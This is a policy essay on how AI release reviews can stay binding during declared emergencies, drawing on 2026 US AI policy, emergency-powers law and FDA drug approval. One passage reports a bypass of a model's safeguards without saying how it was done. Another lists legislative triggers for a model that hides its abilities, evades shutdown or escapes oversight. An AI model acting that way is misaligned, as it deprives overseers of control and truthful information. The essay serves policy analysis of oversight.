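# Designing AI release gates that stay binding during declared emergencies

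## What a release gate is and how an emergency loosens it

A release gate is a review that an AI system must pass before anyone releases it, deploys it or puts it to a new use. Other dangerous technologies have had gates for decades. A drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine, and a utility needs a license before it runs a reactor. The idea is newer for AI and mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

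A release gate is hardest to maintain during a declared emergency, meaning a formal finding by an authorized official or body that triggers special legal powers. Suppose a foreign state has disabled the computers of several hundred hospitals, and a developer has an unreviewed model that might find out how the intruders got in. Each day spent on review is now another day of harm that people see on the news. The officials who want the model released may well be right, but they will press just as hard when they are wrong. If declaring an emergency is enough to open the gate, it protects the public only when there is no emergency. Designers therefore need to let an emergency speed up the review but not cancel it.

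### The parts of a gate

A gate has four parts. The *trigger* determines which systems need review. US bills often set it at more than 10^26 operations in training, but it can also be a measured skill or a new use, such as targeting weapons. The *reviewer* is whoever examines the system, which may be an agency, an outside laboratory or the developer's own staff. The *standard* is what the system has to show, for instance that it cannot break into a well-defended network unaided. The *consequence* is what follows if the system fails, and it ranges from a ban on release to bad press alone. It also has to cover what happens if the reviewer runs out of time, because an unfinished review leaves someone worse off.

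*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would borrow from older fields to fill in these parts. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face "real consequences". The proposal starts from the complaint that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Such a company runs all four parts of its own gate, so very little prevents the gate from being loosened in an emergency.

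### Five ways to loosen it

Take the hospital attack again, and assume a law that requires a 30-day test of the model's hacking skills before release.

The most open way to exempt a developer from a release requirement in a particular case is a formal waiver. A waiver is at least signed, so a court or committee can later ask who granted it and why.

Under a lower standard, the model is still tested, but the test is easier to pass. The reviewer might run three attack scenarios where the rules call for thirty, or accept the developer's own results. The model still passes on paper, so the change is harder for outsiders to spot. It matters a lot when the lower standard is set, because lawmakers can set one before an emergency and include a minimum, while an official who improvises one in the second week of a war has no minimum to follow.

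A model can be released because a deadline passed, without anyone deciding to release it. If the law treats silence as approval after 30 days, and the testing staff spend those days helping hospitals, the model is released untested.

A president can replace the reviewer without changing the trigger, the standard or the consequence, either by dismissing the head of the testing agency or by moving the review to a department that wants the model. The new reviewer can then find the evidence sufficient.

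The gate can also be bypassed through secrecy, another legal power or new legislation. An override, by contrast, is a procedure in the gate's own law for setting its result aside, so lawmakers have chosen in advance who may use it and on what grounds. A bypass is subject only to the conditions on the power used instead, and there may be none.

These routes substitute for one another. If a law forbids waivers but leaves the agency head open to dismissal, people may just pursue dismissal instead of a waiver, so it makes little sense to judge one protection without checking which routes the others leave open.

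### The US gate in December 2026

The United States has no federal release gate in this full sense. It has a voluntary review, which President Trump set up on June 2, 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The trigger is the most developed part. Agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The order has a threshold for falling under the review but none for passing it. The order also sets no consequence, and section 3(c) rules out using the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The government gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

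Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", organizations that get it early. The order sets no interval between that release and the public one. Some accounts, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer, instead describe the 30 days as a window before public release.

A draft of the order had allowed 90 days. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, connect the cut to worries in the White House and the industry about opening the door to regulation. They add that companies can choose when and how to take part, and the only sanction they foresee is criticism if a company declines testing and its model later does harm. The review extends voluntary testing agreements that developers already had with CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. By May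 these agreements covered Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Agencies finished the detailed framework by its deadline in early August. Participation was voluntary for the laboratories, wrote Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so nobody outside a small circle could check the details. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. Officials had given part of the answer at a closed White House meeting with AI companies on August 4. They said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, fall outside the tests for now, as 高 (2026)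 reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This exemption leaves a large gap in what triggers the tests, since a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director, as reviewer, both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers as independent assessors while leaving the final decision to the agencies. Giving both powers to one person would matter more in an emergency, because a single new appointment could change both the threshold and how it is applied.

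Critics nevertheless call the result de facto licensing, citing what happened in the weeks after the signing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, gives the fullest version of this argument. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, after telling officials who the partners were. In early July the administration reportedly gave the company a "green light" for the broad launch. The framework itself has no consequence for refusing, but critics argue that the government's export-control power provides one.

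HSF Kramer similarly argues that companies take a risk by staying out of a voluntary review when the government can impose export controls at the last minute. In 高's report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement "soft compliance" and thinks a company can't realistically refuse once the White House regards its model as a security risk. Cooper and colleagues took a more relaxed view on June 8, four days before the export controls.

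The argument is convincing about pressure but less so about a settled system, because it draws on two companies in one summer, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. The government also did not clearly break its own order, since section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes, and section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers unchanged.

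In an emergency, what this arrangement is called matters less than its lack of the protections that come with an ordinary license. An ordinary license has a published standard, and the applicant can usually appeal a refusal. Here officials can hold a model back with one request and allow its release with another, and the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. There would be no binding rule to waive in an emergency.

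Since the summer, the White House and the companies have added commitments but no power to block releases. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though CBS News quotes a description of it as "morally binding" (*Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House released with leading companies, as a path toward self-regulation.

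In October Trump named four officials to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its leaders warned companies against reporting incidents late. On October 15 they adopted a charter that set a 120-day deadline, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. According to the White House, they discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Members of Congress have introduced bills, including the FRONTIER Act, but as of early December 2026 the June order remains the basis of federal review.

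### When a review is worth its delay

Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious defect, *s* the chance that the review catches it, *L* the loss if the model goes out with the defect, *h* the harm from each day of waiting, and *d* the number of days the review takes. Review is worth its delay when

*p · s · L > h · d*

The left side is the loss that the review prevents on average, and the right side is the loss caused by waiting. The left side minus the right side is the review's net gain over a waiver. A waiver has a value of zero because it involves no review to prevent losses or cause delay.

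The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. They are based on a 2% chance of a serious defect and a loss of 1,000,000, measured in the same unit as the harm of waiting.

| Option | Chance of catching the defect | Loss prevented on average | Net gain at *h* = 200 | Net gain at *h* = 1,000 | Beats a waiver while *h* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 50% | 10,000 | 4,000 | −20,000 | 333 |
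| 10-day review | 40% | 8,000 | 6,000 | −2,000 | 800 |
| 5-day review | 30% | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Waiver | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

When waiting costs 200 a day, the 10-day review does best. Extending it to 30 days would cost another 4,000 and add only 2,000 of protection. When waiting costs 1,000 a day, a waiver beats both of these reviews, and signing it would be reasonable if they were the only alternatives. But a 5-day review beats the waiver by 1,000, even though it misses most defects. The waiver becomes the best of these options only when waiting costs more than 1,200 a day. A short review can therefore beat a waiver even when delay is very costly, provided that someone has worked out beforehand which tests are worth running in five days.

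This is hard in practice because officials can count *h* during a crisis but can only estimate *p* and *L*. Hospitals report cancelled operations every morning, while the risk of a defect is a guess about a model that has not yet done any harm. Small differences in that guess can change whether the review is worthwhile. At 1,000 a day, a 10-day review loses 2,000 if the chance of a defect is 2% and gains 2,000 if it is 3%, and no reviewer can tell 2% from 3% in a week. An official under pressure will tend to give the counted number more weight than the estimated ones. The emergency may also raise *p* and *L*, since a developer in a hurry makes more mistakes and a model with access to hospital networks can do more damage than one that answers questions.

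The inequality also assumes that catching a defect prevents the loss, which is true only if someone acts on the finding. If those in charge act on bad results only part of the time, the value of the review shrinks in proportion. At 200 a day, the 30-day review breaks even only if they act on bad results 60% of the time, and the 10-day review only if they do so 25% of the time. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require anyone to act on them. The formula also omits false alarms, which keep a sound model from people who need it. A fuller version would subtract the harm from those delays.

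### What it means for a gate to hold

A gate *held* if, under real emergency pressure, reviewers carried out its core check and the result could still stop or change the decision. The core check is the part of the review that addresses the danger the gate exists for, so a gate can drop paperwork and still hold. A fast approval counts if a bad finding would have changed the outcome. The evidence for this is usually indirect: refusals in similar cases, conditions attached to the approval, or an approval later withdrawn. A gate that never came under pressure provides no evidence either way. A gate can also hold and still give the wrong answer, because the test is whether the check could change the decision, not whether the reviewers judged well.

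Government pressure changed the GPT-5.6 release, but under this test the episode cannot count as a gate that held. The agencies had not yet finished their framework, the standard was secret, and outsiders cannot tell what check, if any, informed the request or the later go-ahead. No declared emergency prompted the request, either.

AI has almost no cases of its own, so the evidence has to come from drug regulation, surveillance, species protection, nuclear safety and war. Few cases are well documented, and anyone who collects them picks them by hand. Bypasses that stayed secret are missing from the record, and historians rarely write about reviewers who quietly did their job during an emergency, so even the direction of the bias is unclear. The sample is also too small to settle much. If five gates were drawn at random and all of them held, the failure rate could still be as high as about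 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Real gates also combine several safeguards. When an independent reviewer, a firm deadline and a narrow override all protected the same decision, the outcome alone does not show which of them mattered. The technologies differ too. A regulator can pull a bad batch of medicine from the shelves, but cannot remove a model from every computer that has a copy. A single case can still establish a mechanism. One clear failure proves that a gate can be bypassed in a particular way, and the documents often name the people who bypassed it. If the gate held, the case proves that its design can work with those officials and under that much pressure.

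## Who may declare the emergency

If declaring an emergency speeds up a gate, whoever can declare one controls the gate's speed. Suppose the law in the hospital example cuts the 30-day test to five days once an official declares a cyber emergency. If the official who wants the model released can also sign the declaration, that official can shorten the test without anyone else's agreement. If someone else has to sign, the official must first convince a person who gains less from the release, which takes time the hospitals may not have.

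### Self-declaration and its alternatives

Letting the executive declare the emergency has practical advantages. A president sees the intelligence reports first, can act at any hour, and answers to voters for the result. A legislature may be in recess, and a judge may know nothing about network intrusions. But an official who gets new powers by declaring an emergency has an incentive to conclude that one exists. When the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", a line that Diamond revives in *One Emergency After Another* (2026).

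The Roman Republic is the classic example of withholding emergency powers from those who judge whether they are needed. When the Senate thought that a crisis called for a dictator, it advised a consul to name one, and by custom the consul named somebody else. The dictator served for at most six months. The arrangement rested on custom, though, and in the first century BC Sulla and Caesar, who had armies, took the office on their own terms.

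Under Germany's constitution, the government applies for a "state of defence", but parliament declares it, by two-thirds of the votes cast and with the consent of the chamber that represents the states. If an armed attack has begun and the responsible bodies cannot decide at once, the declaration counts as made from the moment the attack started. Germany has never used these provisions, so nobody knows how they would work under pressure.

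The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a compromise in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive may declare an emergency and act alone for a week or two, after which the emergency lapses unless the legislature votes to extend it. The required vote rises from a simple majority for the first two or three months to 60% for the next two, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on. South Africa has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones. One objection is that at Ackerman's last stage, 21 of 100 senators could end the emergency in the middle of a real attack. A defender can reply that by then the legislature has had half a year to pass an ordinary law.

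Ackerman was thinking about powers such as detention, which a government uses day after day, whereas releasing a model takes an afternoon. The rising majorities would limit how many later models could be released under emergency rules, but they would not stop the executive from releasing the first one before any vote.

### The National Emergencies Act

The United States allows self-declaration and checks it afterwards. In 1973 a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Little recounts on the History Channel's website. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set up a procedure for new ones.

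The president declares an emergency by proclamation, sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it. The act doesn't define an emergency, and nobody else has to agree that there is one. The president must also name the statutes that grant the powers to be used, so Congress and the courts at least know which laws to examine.

The emergency then ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of renewal in the 90 days before. The person who declared the emergency, or a successor in the same office, therefore decides whether it continues, and the act requires no new evidence for renewal.

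Congress can end an emergency early, and the act requires each house to consider doing so every six months. Under the 1976 version, a simple majority in both houses could end an emergency without the president's approval. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) arose after the House of Representatives, acting alone under a similar provision, voted to reverse an immigration judge's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress therefore rewrote the termination procedure in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

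Before *Chadha*, 51 senators and a majority of the House could end an emergency. Now 34 senators can keep one in force by sustaining the president's veto, because an override takes two-thirds of both houses. At the last stage of Ackerman's scheme, a president would need 80 senators to continue an emergency.

*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) reports that before 2019, presidents had declared only five emergencies outside economic sanctions, each after a sudden event such as the September 11 attacks or Hurricane Katrina. That year, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to get money for a wall. Both houses voted to end it, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of an override. Earlier presidents had shown restraint out of habit, and the act had no provision that could restrain a president who did not.

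The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 national emergencies in force, and other counts are slightly lower. The first entry in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) is also the oldest still in force, the Iran emergency that President Carter declared on November 14, 1979. A White House notice (2025) continued it for another year, to November 2026. Many of these declarations support sanctions that most of Congress probably likes, so their age alone doesn't prove abuse. But an AI gate that opened whenever a national emergency was in force would have been open continuously since November 1979.

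### How far courts test a declaration

American judges rarely ask whether an emergency is real. They are more willing to ask whether the statute grants the power the president claims, which was the question in the most important recent case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that the act does not authorize tariffs. The justices did not decide whether trade deficits that had lasted for decades were an emergency. The ruling left the declarations and the president's other powers in place, and the same day Trump announced a new worldwide tariff under a different trade law, which allows such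 tariffs for 150 days.

Judges looked harder at the facts when the government stopped work on offshore wind farms. On December 22, 2025, the Interior Department halted five projects under construction, citing classified Pentagon findings on national security. The main stated concern was radar interference. Within about six weeks, federal judges had let work resume on all five. Judge Royce Lamberth, who heard two of the cases, read classified material and still sided with the developers. At Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, the department's order stopped construction of new turbines but let finished ones keep running, which made little sense if running turbines were the danger.

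These were preliminary rulings, and they concerned an agency's security finding, not a presidential declaration. Judges may be more willing to question an agency, because ordinary administrative law requires it to explain its decisions. This suggests that lawmakers who want courts to scrutinize an emergency declaration should give the power to declare to an agency and require written reasons.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

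The closest case in AI, the export-control order of June 12, 2026, involved no declared emergency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used standing powers that required only that his own department find a risk.

Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reportedly found a way around the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order came about 24 hours after the discovery, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

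Lutnick's letter, an order meant to make a model safer, reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models for safety.

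The government and Anthropic describe the evidence very differently. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports the government's version, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a credible partner had shown the bypass could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter it received gave no specifics and that officials had provided evidence only verbally. The company thought the technique amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and said the technique had exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

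Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but the tests are specific enough for others to repeat. The government has published nothing comparable.

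In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed the risk assessment to CAISI and said other departments had not reviewed the order because letters of this type do not require such review. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since a strong safeguard can still have a weakness, but without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell what CAISI concluded before June 12.

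#### The law behind the letter

The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Such "is informed" letters are common for chip exports, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

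The law probably doesn't reach that far. The regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners. The department had also said in three advisory opinions that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released any technology to that user. The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, which means training its own model on many of another model's answers. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible, because a model's answers might count as controlled technical information. Mayer Brown also accepts that the reported hacking skills gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

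On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence, the criteria for lifting the order, and the name of whoever would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act prescribes for identifying emerging technologies.

No court has ruled on any of this. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a California company whose Canadian programmers had lost access to Fable, sued to have the order set aside. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the company's law firm.

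Anthropic's own lawsuits concern an earlier dispute, in which the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Judge Rita Lin struck down that label on August 27, writing that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Michigan Public reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) that a narrower case over a different rule was then still before the appeals court in Washington. Some observers suspect that the June order was part of the same dispute. Lin's ruling makes that suspicion more reasonable but doesn't prove it, because Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act.

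#### From restricting a release to permitting one

The danger for a release gate is an emergency declaration that permits a release. This order restricted one, but on June 26 Lutnick determined that suitable safeguards were in place and exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later the department lifted the remaining controls, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Public access to Fable returned on July 1. Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). An emergency power to release models would probably look much like the second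 letter. The same official had found the risk and then found it resolved, without publishing a standard for either finding.

A declaration that lets a dangerous model out early would also meet less resistance, because the developer and its customers would be happy with it. Legion went to court 11 days after the order because it was losing business, and the tariff and wind cases also came from companies with money at stake. The people the model may harm later would struggle to get a hearing, since in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending" before someone can sue over it. The courts' recent firmness is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a permissive declaration. The law that creates the gate could help by giving someone, perhaps the reviewer, the right to sue.

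Mistakes also differ in how easily officials can undo them. Anthropic's customers lost 18 days of access in a wrongful shutdown, which is serious for a small company but temporary, while a release of weights is permanent.

### Triggers in AI proposals

The June order made Congress more interested in emergency powers over AI. Bullock argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that even if the order was justified, officials had to improvise it from laws not written for AI and gave the company no due process. Several proposals would create a proper procedure. They all concern stopping a model, but their triggers show how drafters think about who should decide.

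| Power | Who decides | Who else has a say | What the decider must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 letter | Commerce Secretary | Nobody, according to Kessler's account of such letters | An unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | An Under Secretary, who need not agree | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | The Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, as consultants | An immediate threat to public safety or national security |
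| ARI's blueprint | Named senior officials | A court, if the order is to outlast 72 hours | Present or imminent severe harm |

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a Commerce Secretary could probably find that several of today's leading models pose an *imminent* catastrophic risk. The bill sets a high threshold for the harm, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon. But it defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" chance of that harm, and an imminent one as a "present or impending" risk. Read literally, this requires the danger to exist now, but the harm may be years away.

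The bill's procedure gives the Secretary further discretion. The Secretary can issue a first, provisional order on only a preliminary determination, before any technical assessment. The developer can ask for a hearing, but the Secretary holds it or picks the officer who does. Courts cannot review the order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional claims. Since a provisional order can last 45 days, the Secretary could impose another shutdown as long as June's, which lasted 18 days, and withdraw the order before a judge could review whether the risk was real.

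In other ways the bill improves on what happened in June. Each order must state what would end it, which was one of the questions that the four members, including the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, had asked Lutnick. The bill also bars the president and every agency from restricting a model on this ground in any other way. That would prevent a repeat of the June letter unless officials gave a different ground, such as diversion to foreign spies.

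The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has more concrete triggers, including a model that hides its abilities, evades shutdown or escapes human oversight, and an incident that causes great loss of life or economic damage. An outsider could check some of these against logs, which makes them harder to apply too broadly than a general finding of risk. One department still has the power to decide, and the two officials it consults serve the same president.

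*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has the loosest definition of an emergency and the strongest outside check. An official's order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If the government does, the order stays in force, again for a limited time, while the court hears the case on a fast schedule. The court can uphold the order only if the government provides substantial evidence.

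This sequence would not apply directly to a power to release a model. If the model ran on the developer's own servers, a court could end access after 72 hours, and most of the exposure would stop. If the developer had published the weights, a hearing after the release would come too late, so the court would have to approve the release beforehand.

### A narrow definition or a separate declarer

A narrow definition did little to constrain Lutnick in June. The regulation he cited names a specific danger and a limited set of countries, but he applied it to the whole world. In the tariff case, the wording of the law constrained the president only because six justices read it differently than he did. A definition seems to work when someone other than the declarer applies it and can act before the matter is over.

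A separate body is not enough by itself either. Congress is independent of the president but has been a weak check under the National Emergencies Act, because an emergency continues unless two-thirds of both houses object. An emergency must instead fail unless the second body agrees to it. That body must also be independent in practice. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary is not, because the Secretary appoints that official and can ignore the official's advice.

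If lawmakers could have only one of the two protections, requiring a separate declarer's consent looks like the better choice, although the evidence is thin. Germany's version is untested, and ARI's is a proposal. Existing American laws differ. Under drug law, one department's secretary sometimes finds the threat before another declares that it justifies emergency authorizations. Under the Endangered Species Act, the defense secretary's finding is enough to force an exemption.

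Whether a declaration needs a second signature also depends on what it allows. With the illustrative figures from the earlier table, suppose there is no real emergency, so each day of waiting loses only 50. The normal 30-day review then has a net gain of 8,500. A false declaration reduces this to 5,750 if it leads to a five-day review and to zero if it leads to a waiver, so the waiver loses about three times as much. An official who wants the release could therefore be allowed to declare an emergency alone when the only effect is a faster review with fixed minimum checks. Someone else should have to agree first to anything that skips the core check.

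## Faster drug approval and what it did to the checks

Letting one official speed up a review is safe only if the faster review still catches most of the problems a slower one would. US drug regulation has the longest record on this. Since the early 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run several faster routes to approval alongside the normal one, and researchers have followed the approved drugs for years. These routes are separate from emergency use authorization and don't depend on a declared emergency, so they are better evidence about the effects of faster review than about the effects of emergencies.

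### The normal review

Most of a drug's development time passes before the FDA's review starts. The company tests the drug on animals, then on a few dozen people to find a safe dose, then on a few hundred patients, and finally in trials that may enroll thousands. In a controlled trial, some patients get the drug and others get a placebo or an existing treatment. If the assignment is random and one group does better, the drug is the most likely explanation. The law requires well-controlled studies to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and the FDA then weighs the benefits against the risks.

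When the company applies for approval, FDA staff take up to 60 days to check that nothing essential is missing. Physicians, statisticians and chemists then go through the data, often rerunning the company's analyses, and inspectors may visit the factory. The FDA aims to decide within ten months. It adopted such targets in 1992 in return for review fees from drug companies. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law obliges the FDA to meet a deadline, and if it misses one, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides.

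### Four faster routes

The FDA has four long-standing programs for speeding up promising drugs, mostly for serious diseases. A drug can be in several of them at once.

| Program | What gets shorter | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Priority review | The FDA's reading time, from ten months to six | The usual evidence |
| Fast track | The gaps between steps, through more meetings and early submission of finished sections | The usual evidence |
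| Breakthrough therapy | The trials, because senior FDA staff help to design more efficient ones | The usual legal standard, though often from smaller trials |
| Accelerated approval | The trials, because they measure an early sign of benefit | A surrogate measure now and a confirmatory trial later |

A surrogate is an early measurement that doctors expect to predict what patients care about. In cancer it's often the share of patients whose tumors shrink, which shows up in months, while a difference in survival can take years. Accelerated approval goes back to the AIDS epidemic, when many patients would have died before a survival trial finished.

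Accelerated approval does not change the FDA's review time, according to CenterWatch's *FDA expedites drug/biologic development and approval*, but it may give reviewers weaker evidence to assess. Priority review instead gives them less time to assess the usual evidence. A hurried reviewer can overlook a problem in the file that a second review might still find, but rereading the file can't show whether a drug extends survival if the trials never measured it.

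### Approvals just before the deadline

FDA reviewers tend to finish shortly before a deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, tested whether hurrying does harm by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. If reviewers had cut corners to finish, more drugs in the first group should later have been withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. In the original data, this happened to 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3% of the others.

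The FDA replied that its own records showed no statistically significant difference, and it found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings but said the agency had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that when Carpenter extended the data through 2007, the rates rose to 20% and 9.7%, so the rate for deadline drugs was about twice that for the others instead of three times.

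Those corrected percentages come to about 13 deadline drugs and 11 others. Chance alone would rarely produce so wide a gap, but the gap is based on very few drugs. If rechecking the approval dates moved four of the 13 into the other group, the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

The comparison could also mislead even with cleaner data, because reviewers spend longest on the applications that worry them, so doubtful drugs may pile up near the deadline even if nobody rushes. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalyzed a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and colleagues. With corrected data and more controls for differences between the drugs, they found no robust or significant link. Neither side was disinterested, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter was defending an earlier finding.

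Downing and colleagues (2017) later found a similar pattern in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, which followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety alerts. About a third (71) had at least one such event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Drugs approved close to a deadline had events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had events at a little under half the rate of the rest.

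Some of those reviews were probably quick because the evidence was strong. Still, this result makes it hard to believe that a short review is dangerous in itself. The more plausible danger is a deadline that arrives while reviewers still have doubts. For an AI gate, that is a reason to let reviewers extend a five-day review when they have found something they can't yet explain.

### Evidence promised for later

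Accelerated approval postpones part of the check, so it depends on the company finishing the confirmatory trial. Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

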